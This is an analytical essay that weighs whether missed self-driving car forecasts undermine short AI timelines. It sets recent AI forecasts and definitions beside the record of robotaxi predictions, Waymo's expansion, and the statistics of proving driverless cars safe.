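# Short AI Timelines and the Record of Failed Technology Forecasts

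## The argument that past misses discredit short AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters with short timelines think there is a substantial chance of human-level AI (AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans) within about ten years, and often within five. Several moved their forecasts earlier during 2026, and by November some expected AI systems to take over AI research in 2027.

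A common argument against short AI timelines is that today's confident predictions that AI will soon match human experts deserve no more trust than the confident predictions, made around 2014, that cars would soon drive themselves. Some of those earlier predictions came from people in charge of the companies concerned, and the cars did not arrive on time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a version of this argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). ("AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for human-level AI.) In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared the mood of the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018.

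### Premises and conclusions

In steps, the reply is:

1. Confident near-term forecasts of self-driving cars failed.
2. Near-term forecasts of human-level AI resemble them.
3. So near-term forecasts of human-level AI deserve little or no weight.

The car forecasts and the AI forecasts share a confident tone, companies with money at stake and a reliance on machine learning, but a shared feature matters only if it helped cause the car forecasts to fail. If they failed because people believed executives who were raising money, the lesson applies to any forecast that relies on executives. If they failed because even a very rare bad mistake is unacceptable for a car in traffic, the lesson applies to other work with that property, and it is an open question how much of a programmer's or a researcher's work has it. Driverless taxis did arrive, years late and at first in very few cities. That delay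 is a reason to expect advanced AI later than forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will never arrive.

Sceptics draw at least three conclusions from the argument and often shift between them. The first is that everybody can ignore short timelines. The second is that short timelines may be right but deserve a lower probability than forecasters give them. The third is that a forecaster's confidence counts for little, so anyone who wants to be taken seriously has to offer other evidence.

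The demand for evidence is the easiest to defend, since one notorious failure is enough to show that confidence can be a poor guide. Lowering a probability is harder to defend, because the sceptic has to say by how much. To justify ignoring a forecast, the sceptic has to show that its probability is too low to affect what anyone does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a disagreement from late November 2026 about the chance that an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems) will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for short timelines, put it above 50%. A sceptic would have to cut Kokotajlo's number by more than half to reach Erdil's, yet the two men agreed that either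 number calls for a serious plan. The views of two podcast guests don't settle the matter, but a reader who shares their view of the stakes can discount the forecast heavily and still have good reason not to ignore it.

### What "taking it seriously" can mean

Some people who urge others to take short timelines seriously ask only that they treat such timelines as possible. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, for example, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) called the possibility of an imminent intelligence explosion "worth taking very seriously" and wrote in the same sentence that nothing is certain.

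Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier lost a string of bets on the arrival of self-driving cars, makes the stronger claim that the event has a sizeable probability. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano estimates a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

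Planning as if the forecast were true goes further than giving it a sizeable probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not go that far in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it collapses when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

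These differences weaken arguments on both sides. A sceptic who shows that 2027 is a poor planning assumption has not shown that it has a low probability. Getting a sceptic to agree that 2027 is possible also does little to support an advocate's case, since many unlikely things are possible.

### Terms used in the dispute

A timeline is most informative as a probability distribution over years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives such forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI good enough to replace a leading AI company's software engineers. Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. People who quote him as predicting "2030" give only his median and leave out the four decades between it and his 90% date. The most likely year can also fall earlier than the median, which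 caused confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events to which she gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. She is overconfident if her probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify, and this applies as much to someone who says "almost certainly not by 2030" as to someone who says "almost certainly by 2030". Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, openly corrected for overconfidence in his own forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, he lowered his model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

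A reference class is the set of past cases treated as comparable to the current one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies had arrived by the promised date, the base rate would be 15%. Different reference classes can support opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers loud public predictions and counts one hit among the five settled so far, a tiny sample. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a wider group over 18 months and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred.

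Much of the recent forecasting relies on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It is hard to say what horizon a model would need to replace people. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one year. By August the group conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

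For cars, the essential distinction is between driver assistance and driverless operation, in which a car carries a passenger with no human driver or safety monitor aboard. A car that keeps its lane while a person watches the road offers driver assistance, however well it does so. Brooks set a strict test for driverless taxis, which must have no safety driver, run on regular streets with ordinary traffic, and carry members of the public who choose the destination and pay.

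### What forecasters expect, and of what

Part of the spread among current forecasts reflects disagreement about AI. Another part arises because the forecasters have different events in mind.

One of the AI Futures Project's several milestones is the automated coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,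 but this is the company's own target and has no probability attached.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a demanding definition of AGI. As Jason Lee (2026) summarises it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI must outdo professionals in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the experts' median as 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that quotations often omit. The panel's median probability of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the 2050 median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Medians across a panel do not multiply exactly, but the unconditional median must be later than 2050.

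Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, falls in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports Metaculus's early 2026 estimates as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. These estimates also vary with the definition of AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

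| Event | Forecaster, 2026 | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April | Median mid-2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, August | Median November 2027; 90% by April 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Automated coder | Halstead, August | Median January 2029; 90% by January 2050 | Lifland and colleagues |
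| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project authors, November | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project authors, November | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI researcher | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 | The Indian Express |
| AGI | Metaculus, early in the year | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | TechBullion |
| Full automation | Erdil, November | Median 2040 | Patel |
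| AGI, demanding definition | Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Lee |

Some forecasts are too vague to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, offers no definition. The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a definition, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments did so in 2027, the forecasts would go untested, which makes them harder to grade than a promise of cars on the road by a certain year.

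The biggest influence on the project's November dates was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent research organisation, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Their simpler extrapolations now place the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, once they had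 filtered it to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, though adding an estimate of the speed-up in May pushed the date later.

This should count as some evidence for a sceptic who wants more than the forecaster's confidence. It is hard to check, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders therefore have fair grounds to believe that progress at one company sped up, but much weaker grounds for any exact figure. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher nevertheless moved from about 2030 to 2027. His supporters can call that responsiveness to evidence,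 while a sceptic may wonder how far to trust a date that moves three years in a few months.

### Questions on which the argument depends

Several of the questions that decide the argument are matters of record. They include what people predicted about self-driving cars, in what words and with what probabilities, and how late the cars were and why. They also include whether forecasters of AI, and of technology in general, have mostly predicted advances too early or have erred in both directions. Whether driving is a good guide to other work is only partly a matter of record. It also takes judgement, because a programmer can test code before anyone relies on it, while a driver in traffic often gets no second attempt.

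The remaining questions are about inference: which past forecasts belong in the reference class, how much their misses should lower a probability of short timelines that also rests on current measurements, and when that probability is too low to act on.

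## What was predicted about self-driving cars and what was delivered

Between 2012 and 2019, executives, officials and journalists predicted dates for three different things and called all of them self-driving cars. The first was a private car that could take its owner anywhere while the owner slept. The second was a robotaxi, a driverless car that members of the public can hail within a limited part of a city. The third and most ambitious was mass adoption, with driverless cars making up a large share of all traffic. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, the robotaxi is a level 4 car, which needs no human driver within set limits of area and weather, and the private car is a level 5 car, which needs none on any road at any time.

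By late 2026 robotaxis were running in about 15 American cities, but privately owned self-driving cars had not arrived and mass adoption was still far off. A forecast may have come true a few years late or still be unfulfilled, depending on which product the forecaster meant, and many forecasters did not say.

### What companies and officials promised

On the day California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could count on one hand the years before people would "be able to experience this" (Mountain View Voice, *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars*, 2012). He expected Google employees to try the cars within a year and the general public to get the technology "several years after that", which points to about 2017. This was looser than the promise of driverless cars within five years that people often attribute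 to him. He also said that the fleet had managed only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, and that this was not good enough. The law still required a person at the wheel.

Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020" and aimed to offer the technology across its range within two vehicle generations. The company spoke of independence for elderly and disabled people, which suggests a car that needs no driver. But it also spoke of "less input from the driver", and its demonstration cars kept to their lanes, changed lanes and avoided collisions on a highway. The announcement could therefore also be read as promising a car that only assists its driver.

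Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts. *Tesla chief says self-driving cars just around corner* (2014) reports that in Tokyo that September he expected "full auto pilot" in as little as five or six years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla will have self-driving cars in three years, Elon Musk says* gives the same estimate, though the three years in its headline applies only to some features. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* quotes him telling Bloomberg Television in October that "maybe five or six years from now" you could "get in the car, go to sleep and wake up at your destination". A longer extract from Hedge Fund Alpha shows that he had just said drivers remained responsible for the system Tesla was then launching. Mic's *Elon Musk Claims Driverless Cars Will Be Safer Than Human Drivers* adds that he allowed two to three more years for safety testing before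 such cars reached the road. He was therefore forecasting a working system in 2019 or 2020 and cars on sale between 2021 and 2023.

Musk also made a separate promise about driver assistance. In 2013 he said that Teslas would drive themselves for 90% of miles within three years, and a year later he said that a Tesla would probably be capable of this in 2015 (Ackerman, 2014, *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*).

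His forecasts of full autonomy then moved closer. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) notes that he predicted it in three years in October 2015 and in two years that December. In the December interview, Fortune (2015) quoted him calling autonomy "a much easier problem than people think it is", one that needed thousands of people for two years. Brooks reproduces a list from the magazine The Ringer in which Musk promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, then (in 2017) safe sleep at the wheel in about two years, then (in April 2019) a million cars the following year that nobody would need to watch. Musk had suggested measuring progress in AI by whether one's predictions come closer or recede each year. Between the end of 2015 and early 2019 his own promised date receded from 2017 to 2020, and it was never more than about two years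 away. The 2019 promise included a network of robotaxis. Safe Home Alabama's *Tesla CEO Plans to Hand the Car Keys to Robots Next Year* also reported that self-driving experts feared Musk was neglecting public safety to lift Tesla's share price.

Other promises were about mass adoption. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, hoped in 2015 that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Gizmodo recalled in 2021 that Lyft's president, John Zimmer, had said in 2016 that most Lyft rides would take place in fully autonomous cars within five years. It also listed Ford's plan for robotaxis without steering wheels and a Baidu executive's plan to sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. The US transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, expected fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021, according to *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). These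 are later summaries and may omit qualifications in the originals.

In 2018, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, ordered up to 62,000 minivans. Because the order was for "up to" that number, it was an option and not a forecast, but it suggests the scale Waymo was preparing for.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
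| Sept 2012 | Brin, Google | People can "experience" driverless cars | About 2017 | None | Three to five years late |
| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Ready with several "Autonomous Drive" models | 2020 | None | Missed, if the cars were to need no driver |
| Oct 2014 | Musk, Tesla | Sleep in the car until it arrives | 2019–20, plus 2–3 years of testing | None ("maybe") | Missed |
| 2015 | Urmson, Google | His son will not need a licence (a hope) | 2020 | None | Missed |
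| Dec 2015 | Musk, Tesla | Full autonomy | 2017 | None | Missed |
| April 2016 | Paul Christiano | Robotaxis in 10 US cities | July 2023 | 60% | Reached by March 2026 |
| 2016 | Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | None | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis without steering wheels | 2021 | None | Missed |
| 2017 | McKinsey | Level 4 cars in limited areas | 2022 | None ("probably") | Met |
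| Jan 2018 | Rodney Brooks | No driverless taxis in 10 major US cities before 2025 | – | None | Correct |
| 2018 | Waymo | Order for up to 62,000 minivans | – | None | At least 3,800 cars of all models in Sept 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk, Tesla | A million Teslas that nobody needs to watch | 2020 | None | Missed |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) updates a chart of 20 predictions by major executives that Brooks has tracked since 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks uses the chart to illustrate hype. It is good evidence of what executives announced, but much weaker evidence of what informed people in general expected.

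### What the doubters expected

Christiano is the only forecaster in the table who gave a number. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023, and he repeated the bet about a dozen times because nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%. Most of the people he consulted in technology and academia thought even 50% was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars thought it seemed crazy. By 2018 his own estimate had fallen below 50%. When the bets fell due, only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly counted, and he lost.

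Some people in the industry doubted that self-driving cars were coming soon. While Musk was promising full autonomy within two years, three of them told Christiano that seven years was too soon to expect the cars in ten cities. This is a small sample, and we have only Christiano's account of what they said, but their forecast was better than Musk's.

The consulting firm McKinsey also made a good forecast. In a 2017 passage that Gizmodo reprinted, it said that level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, at first in limited areas and for specific uses, and that proving them safe might take years.

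Sceptics often cite a later remark by Urmson, who said in 2019 that driverless cars would join the roads over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean that level 5 was that far away, and argued that human-level AI must be at least as far off. Under his post, a reader quoted Urmson's interviews at greater length. In one, Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In another, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Brooks correctly replied that the early deployments would not be level 5, but in the fuller quotation the 30 to 50 years are the time the technology takes to spread after it arrives. Urmson was right about small deployments but much too optimistic about tens of thousands of vehicles, as Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025.

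Brooks's own forecasts are the most systematic on the doubters' side. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of events with dates, most of them marked NET, for "no earlier than". These are the entries on driverless taxis:

| Event | No earlier than | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service in one major US city with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
| Service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct; reached in 2026 |
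| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | About 15 cities so far |
| Service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Disputed |
| Service on all streets of Cambridgeport (Massachusetts) and Greenwich Village (New York) | 2035 | Open |

An entry of this kind fails only if the event happens before the given date. If driverless taxis had never arrived, every row would have counted as a success, so a good score shows that Brooks was not too pessimistic but is little evidence of whether he was too optimistic. He also gave no probabilities. Only one entry in his self-driving table had a latest date, a prediction that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031. Brooks, the best-known doubter, was too optimistic about this. He concedes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that the prediction is "in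 grave danger" because hardly any city has considered such a ban.

In 2019 he also responded to Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis. He correctly predicted that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on regular streets without a safety driver. A single such taxi would have proved him wrong.

### From Phoenix to 15 cities

In 2019 Waymo was running a trial in Phoenix for 400 pre-approved people, with safety staff in the cars. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in some of the city's suburbs. It has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

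General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was ahead for a time. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in a major city's downtown, in San Francisco, and by mid-2023 it was operating or preparing to operate in several other cities. Then a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian for tens of feet just after a human-driven car had hit the person, and the company was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise in December 2024. If Cruise had kept operating, the number of cities with self-driving services would probably have reached ten sooner.

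Waymo's paid rides then grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in 10 cities by March 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* takes the 500,000 figure from the company's announcement on X. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened gradually to riders who had signed up. The Los Angeles Times reported 15 in early November, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reported the same number in December.

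City counts differ by one or two because there is no agreed definition of a city for this purpose. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, mentions 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14, and then says the total is 15 if San Jose is counted separately from San Francisco. Waymo's Bay Area zone extends well into San Jose. After an expansion in November, it covered 350 square miles and included a transit centre in east San Jose, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026).

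Herger's list, which he relays from Bloomberg, is also the best available guide to the fleet's size. It shows more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The total is at least 3,800, and since most entries are minimums, "roughly 4,000" is a fair estimate.

Ridership is less certain. The figure of more than 500,000 paid rides a week dates from early 2026 but still appeared in reports that December. Herger's estimate of about 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week, looks too high. It starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, but the state regulator's data imply an average of under 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

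Those data are the firmest available. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the filing for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million driverless rides in the state that quarter, including 1,528,823 in September, or about 357,000 a week. California has about 55% of the cars on Herger's list, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national figure for September would be around 650,000 a week, though cars in newly opened cities may well be less busy.

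Growth in California has slowed. The quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's, partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months after a series of safety incidents. September's total was a monthly record and 50% above September 2025's, but its weekly rate was only about 8% above the peak in April. The cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter, and 47.9% of miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars were preparing new areas, but the filing does not show which.

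Tesla was far behind. It started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said Austin would have 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said the fleet would double, which would have meant about 60. He also wanted to be in six more cities by then, but by Brooks's account Tesla reached none of them. Reports in December described some Teslas driving in Austin with nobody aboard, but paying customers still rode with a monitor. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver, either inside or in a chase car behind. If so, Tesla had still not delivered the robotaxis Musk had promised for 2020.

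Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built cars with no steering wheel and runs them without staff aboard in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025, its rides were free and open only to people who had applied. By mid-2026 it covered more of San Francisco, though Brooks judged it "still not really available to the public". UA.News reported in December that both companies were expanding into more cities.

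### How late the cars were

Robotaxis that operate in a limited area arrived moderately late. If Brin meant that the public would be able to ride by 2017, service came three years late in the Phoenix suburbs and five years late in San Francisco. McKinsey's forecast was right about the timing, as was Urmson's 2019 forecast of small deployments.

Waymo's ten-city announcement came two years and eight months after Christiano's deadline. He had allowed a little over seven years, and it took almost ten years, about 37% longer.

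A private car that can drive itself anywhere is not yet available. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody was claiming to have reached level 5. Musk's five or six years ended in October 2020, and the extra time for testing ended in October 2023. By mid-2026, his forecast was more than five years past the first date and more than two years past the second.

Mass adoption is so far off that any estimate of the delay in years would be a guess. Liberal.gr notes that Uber handles more than a million passenger trips an hour, so Waymo's 500,000 rides a week equal about half an hour of Uber's trips. Waymo's fleet is about 6% of the number of minivans it arranged to buy in 2018.

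Sceptics who quote Zimmer or Musk and optimists who point to San Francisco can both be right about the record. The sceptics are describing private cars or a mass market, while the optimists are describing a taxi service that operates only within set boundaries.

### Christiano's second forecast

In July 2023, while conceding his bets, Christiano made a new forecast of when the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. His median estimate was 2.5 years, or January 2026, and he had raised it from 2 years within a minute of posting it. He warned that he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements.

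Waymo's ten cities as of March 2026 almost meet this test. Orlando is not among the 50 largest, which leaves nine, but San Jose is, and Waymo was already serving part of it. If San Jose counts, Waymo reached the tenth qualifying city a month or two after his median date.

A stricter reading counts a city only once any member of the public could hail a car. In several cities, only people on an interest list could do so at first. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 4 August that anyone in Dallas could ride, six months after service began there. It announced the same access for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. On this reading, the tenth city came no earlier than August and probably by mid-October, about seven to nine months after the median. Either result is close for a forecast of this kind, although one outcome cannot show that his probabilities are well calibrated.

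He gave a median forecast of 3.5 years, or January 2027, for a harder version in which the service covers more than half of the commutes within each city. That version looks likely to arrive late. In September, Waymo covered about 50 square miles each in Dallas and Houston, and each city spans several hundred.

### Whether Brooks's 2032 prediction has failed

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he declined to mark his prediction wrong. He had created a new category for such cases, "hemming and hawing", which covers products that appear to do what was promised but depend on humans out of sight.

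His main defence is that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean that no human would control the car after the passenger named a destination. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Waymo also relies on customer agents whom riders can call, and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. On this view, Waymo has delivered something useful that differs from what companies promised.

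Waymo's service passes the strict test for driverless taxis that he himself set in 2019, which did not mention remote staff. In mid-2026 he also agreed to count "Waymo style services" toward his prediction about 50 cities, saying that the world had changed. This made little difference to his chances of being right, because Waymo would still have to more than triple its 15 cities during 2027 to prove him wrong. He had expected Waymo to reach 10 cities in 2026, and it reached about 15. If he applied the same relaxed definition to the 2032 entry, he could no longer defend it by pointing to remote staff.

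Brooks has a better argument based on the phrase "arbitrary pick and drop off locations". His 2018 note set the standard as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chose where to collect him and rarely dropped him at his house. A strict judge could say that the predicted event won't have happened until Waymo stops at the door as reliably as a human driver does. But most people who take a driverless car across San Francisco would say it has happened, and by that standard Brooks was too pessimistic by at least seven years.

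## Why self-driving cars took longer than predicted

A car that completes a demonstration drive may still fail far too often to carry passengers without human supervision. Engineers needed years to make failures rare enough. Companies then had to show that the cars were safe and introduce them one area at a time.

### How rare failures have to be

Human drivers crash rarely, so self-driving cars had a high standard to meet. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the policy institute RAND, put the American rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. The death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million. In 2012, Sergey Brin said that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention. On the harsh assumption that every such intervention prevented a crash, the cars alone would have crashed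 about ten times as often as human drivers.

Driving software can crash far more often than a human driver and still look competent. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic. The module crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It had perfect information about traffic lights and nearby vehicles, so the crashes weren't caused by failures to detect them. This result isn't evidence about Waymo's software, but a car that goes 240 miles between crashes could easily get through an afternoon of demonstrations.

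Closing a 2,000-fold gap takes a little more than three tenfold cuts in the failure rate. Each cut takes longer than the last, because engineers learn from failures and have to drive ten times as far to see the same number. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would produce 100 failures to study in about ten hours if a failure occurred every 240 miles. At one failure every 240,000 miles, it would need about thirteen months. Simulation can shorten the wait if the simulated traffic contains the situations in which the car would fail.

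As a self-driving car improves, its remaining failures become more varied. A car might, for example, fail 1,000 times per million miles, with 900 failures in a few common situations, 90 in a hundred less common ones, and 10 spread across thousands of rare ones. Fixing the common situations cuts the failure rate tenfold, and fixing the next hundred cuts it tenfold again. The last 10 failures have little in common, so each fix removes only a tiny part of them.

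A self-driving car should usually stay put after a crash, but sometimes it should move, and two accidents illustrate how hard it is to handle both cases. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped with a pedestrian underneath it, then dragged her as it pulled over to the side of the road. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their cars more cautious about moving after a crash because of the Cruise accident.

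Self-driving cars still have trouble in ordinary situations, not only in freak events. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or disengage are routine for people. A situation that is easy for a human driver can still confuse the software, either because the software has rarely encountered it or for some other reason.

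Some of those who got the timing wrong later gave reliability as the reason. John Q (2021), in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, wrote that successful desert trials had misled him because they had solved "only the easiest part of the problem". A reader's reply summarized an essay by the founder of Starsky Robotics, a failed self-driving truck company. According to the summary, the founder blamed the difficulty of reaching a safe level of reliability and complained that competitors had attracted investors with features that worked only some of the time. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, concluded that he had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough".

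### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even if a self-driving car is already as safe as a human driver, testers have to drive it a very long way to show that it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far, starting with the easiest case, in which the car has no fatal accidents during the test.

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through the mile without one. The chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, the tester needs a run so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 gives

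n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for a very small F the bottom is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3 divided by F. With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths during the test. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the tester would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

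Less serious accidents are easier to measure because there are more of them. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the no-failure test takes only about 4 million miles. Waymo's later results fit this part of the analysis. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo already found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles.

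Regulators want to know whether self-driving cars will cause too many deaths before allowing them on the road, but RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety until a great many were already there. A driving test doesn't solve this problem because, as RAND explained in later testimony, passing one shows that a car has basic skills but not that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

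### Waymo's record at 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. But it has not passed RAND's test, because the test allows no deaths and Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles. Zipper notes that the company was not directly responsible for either crash.

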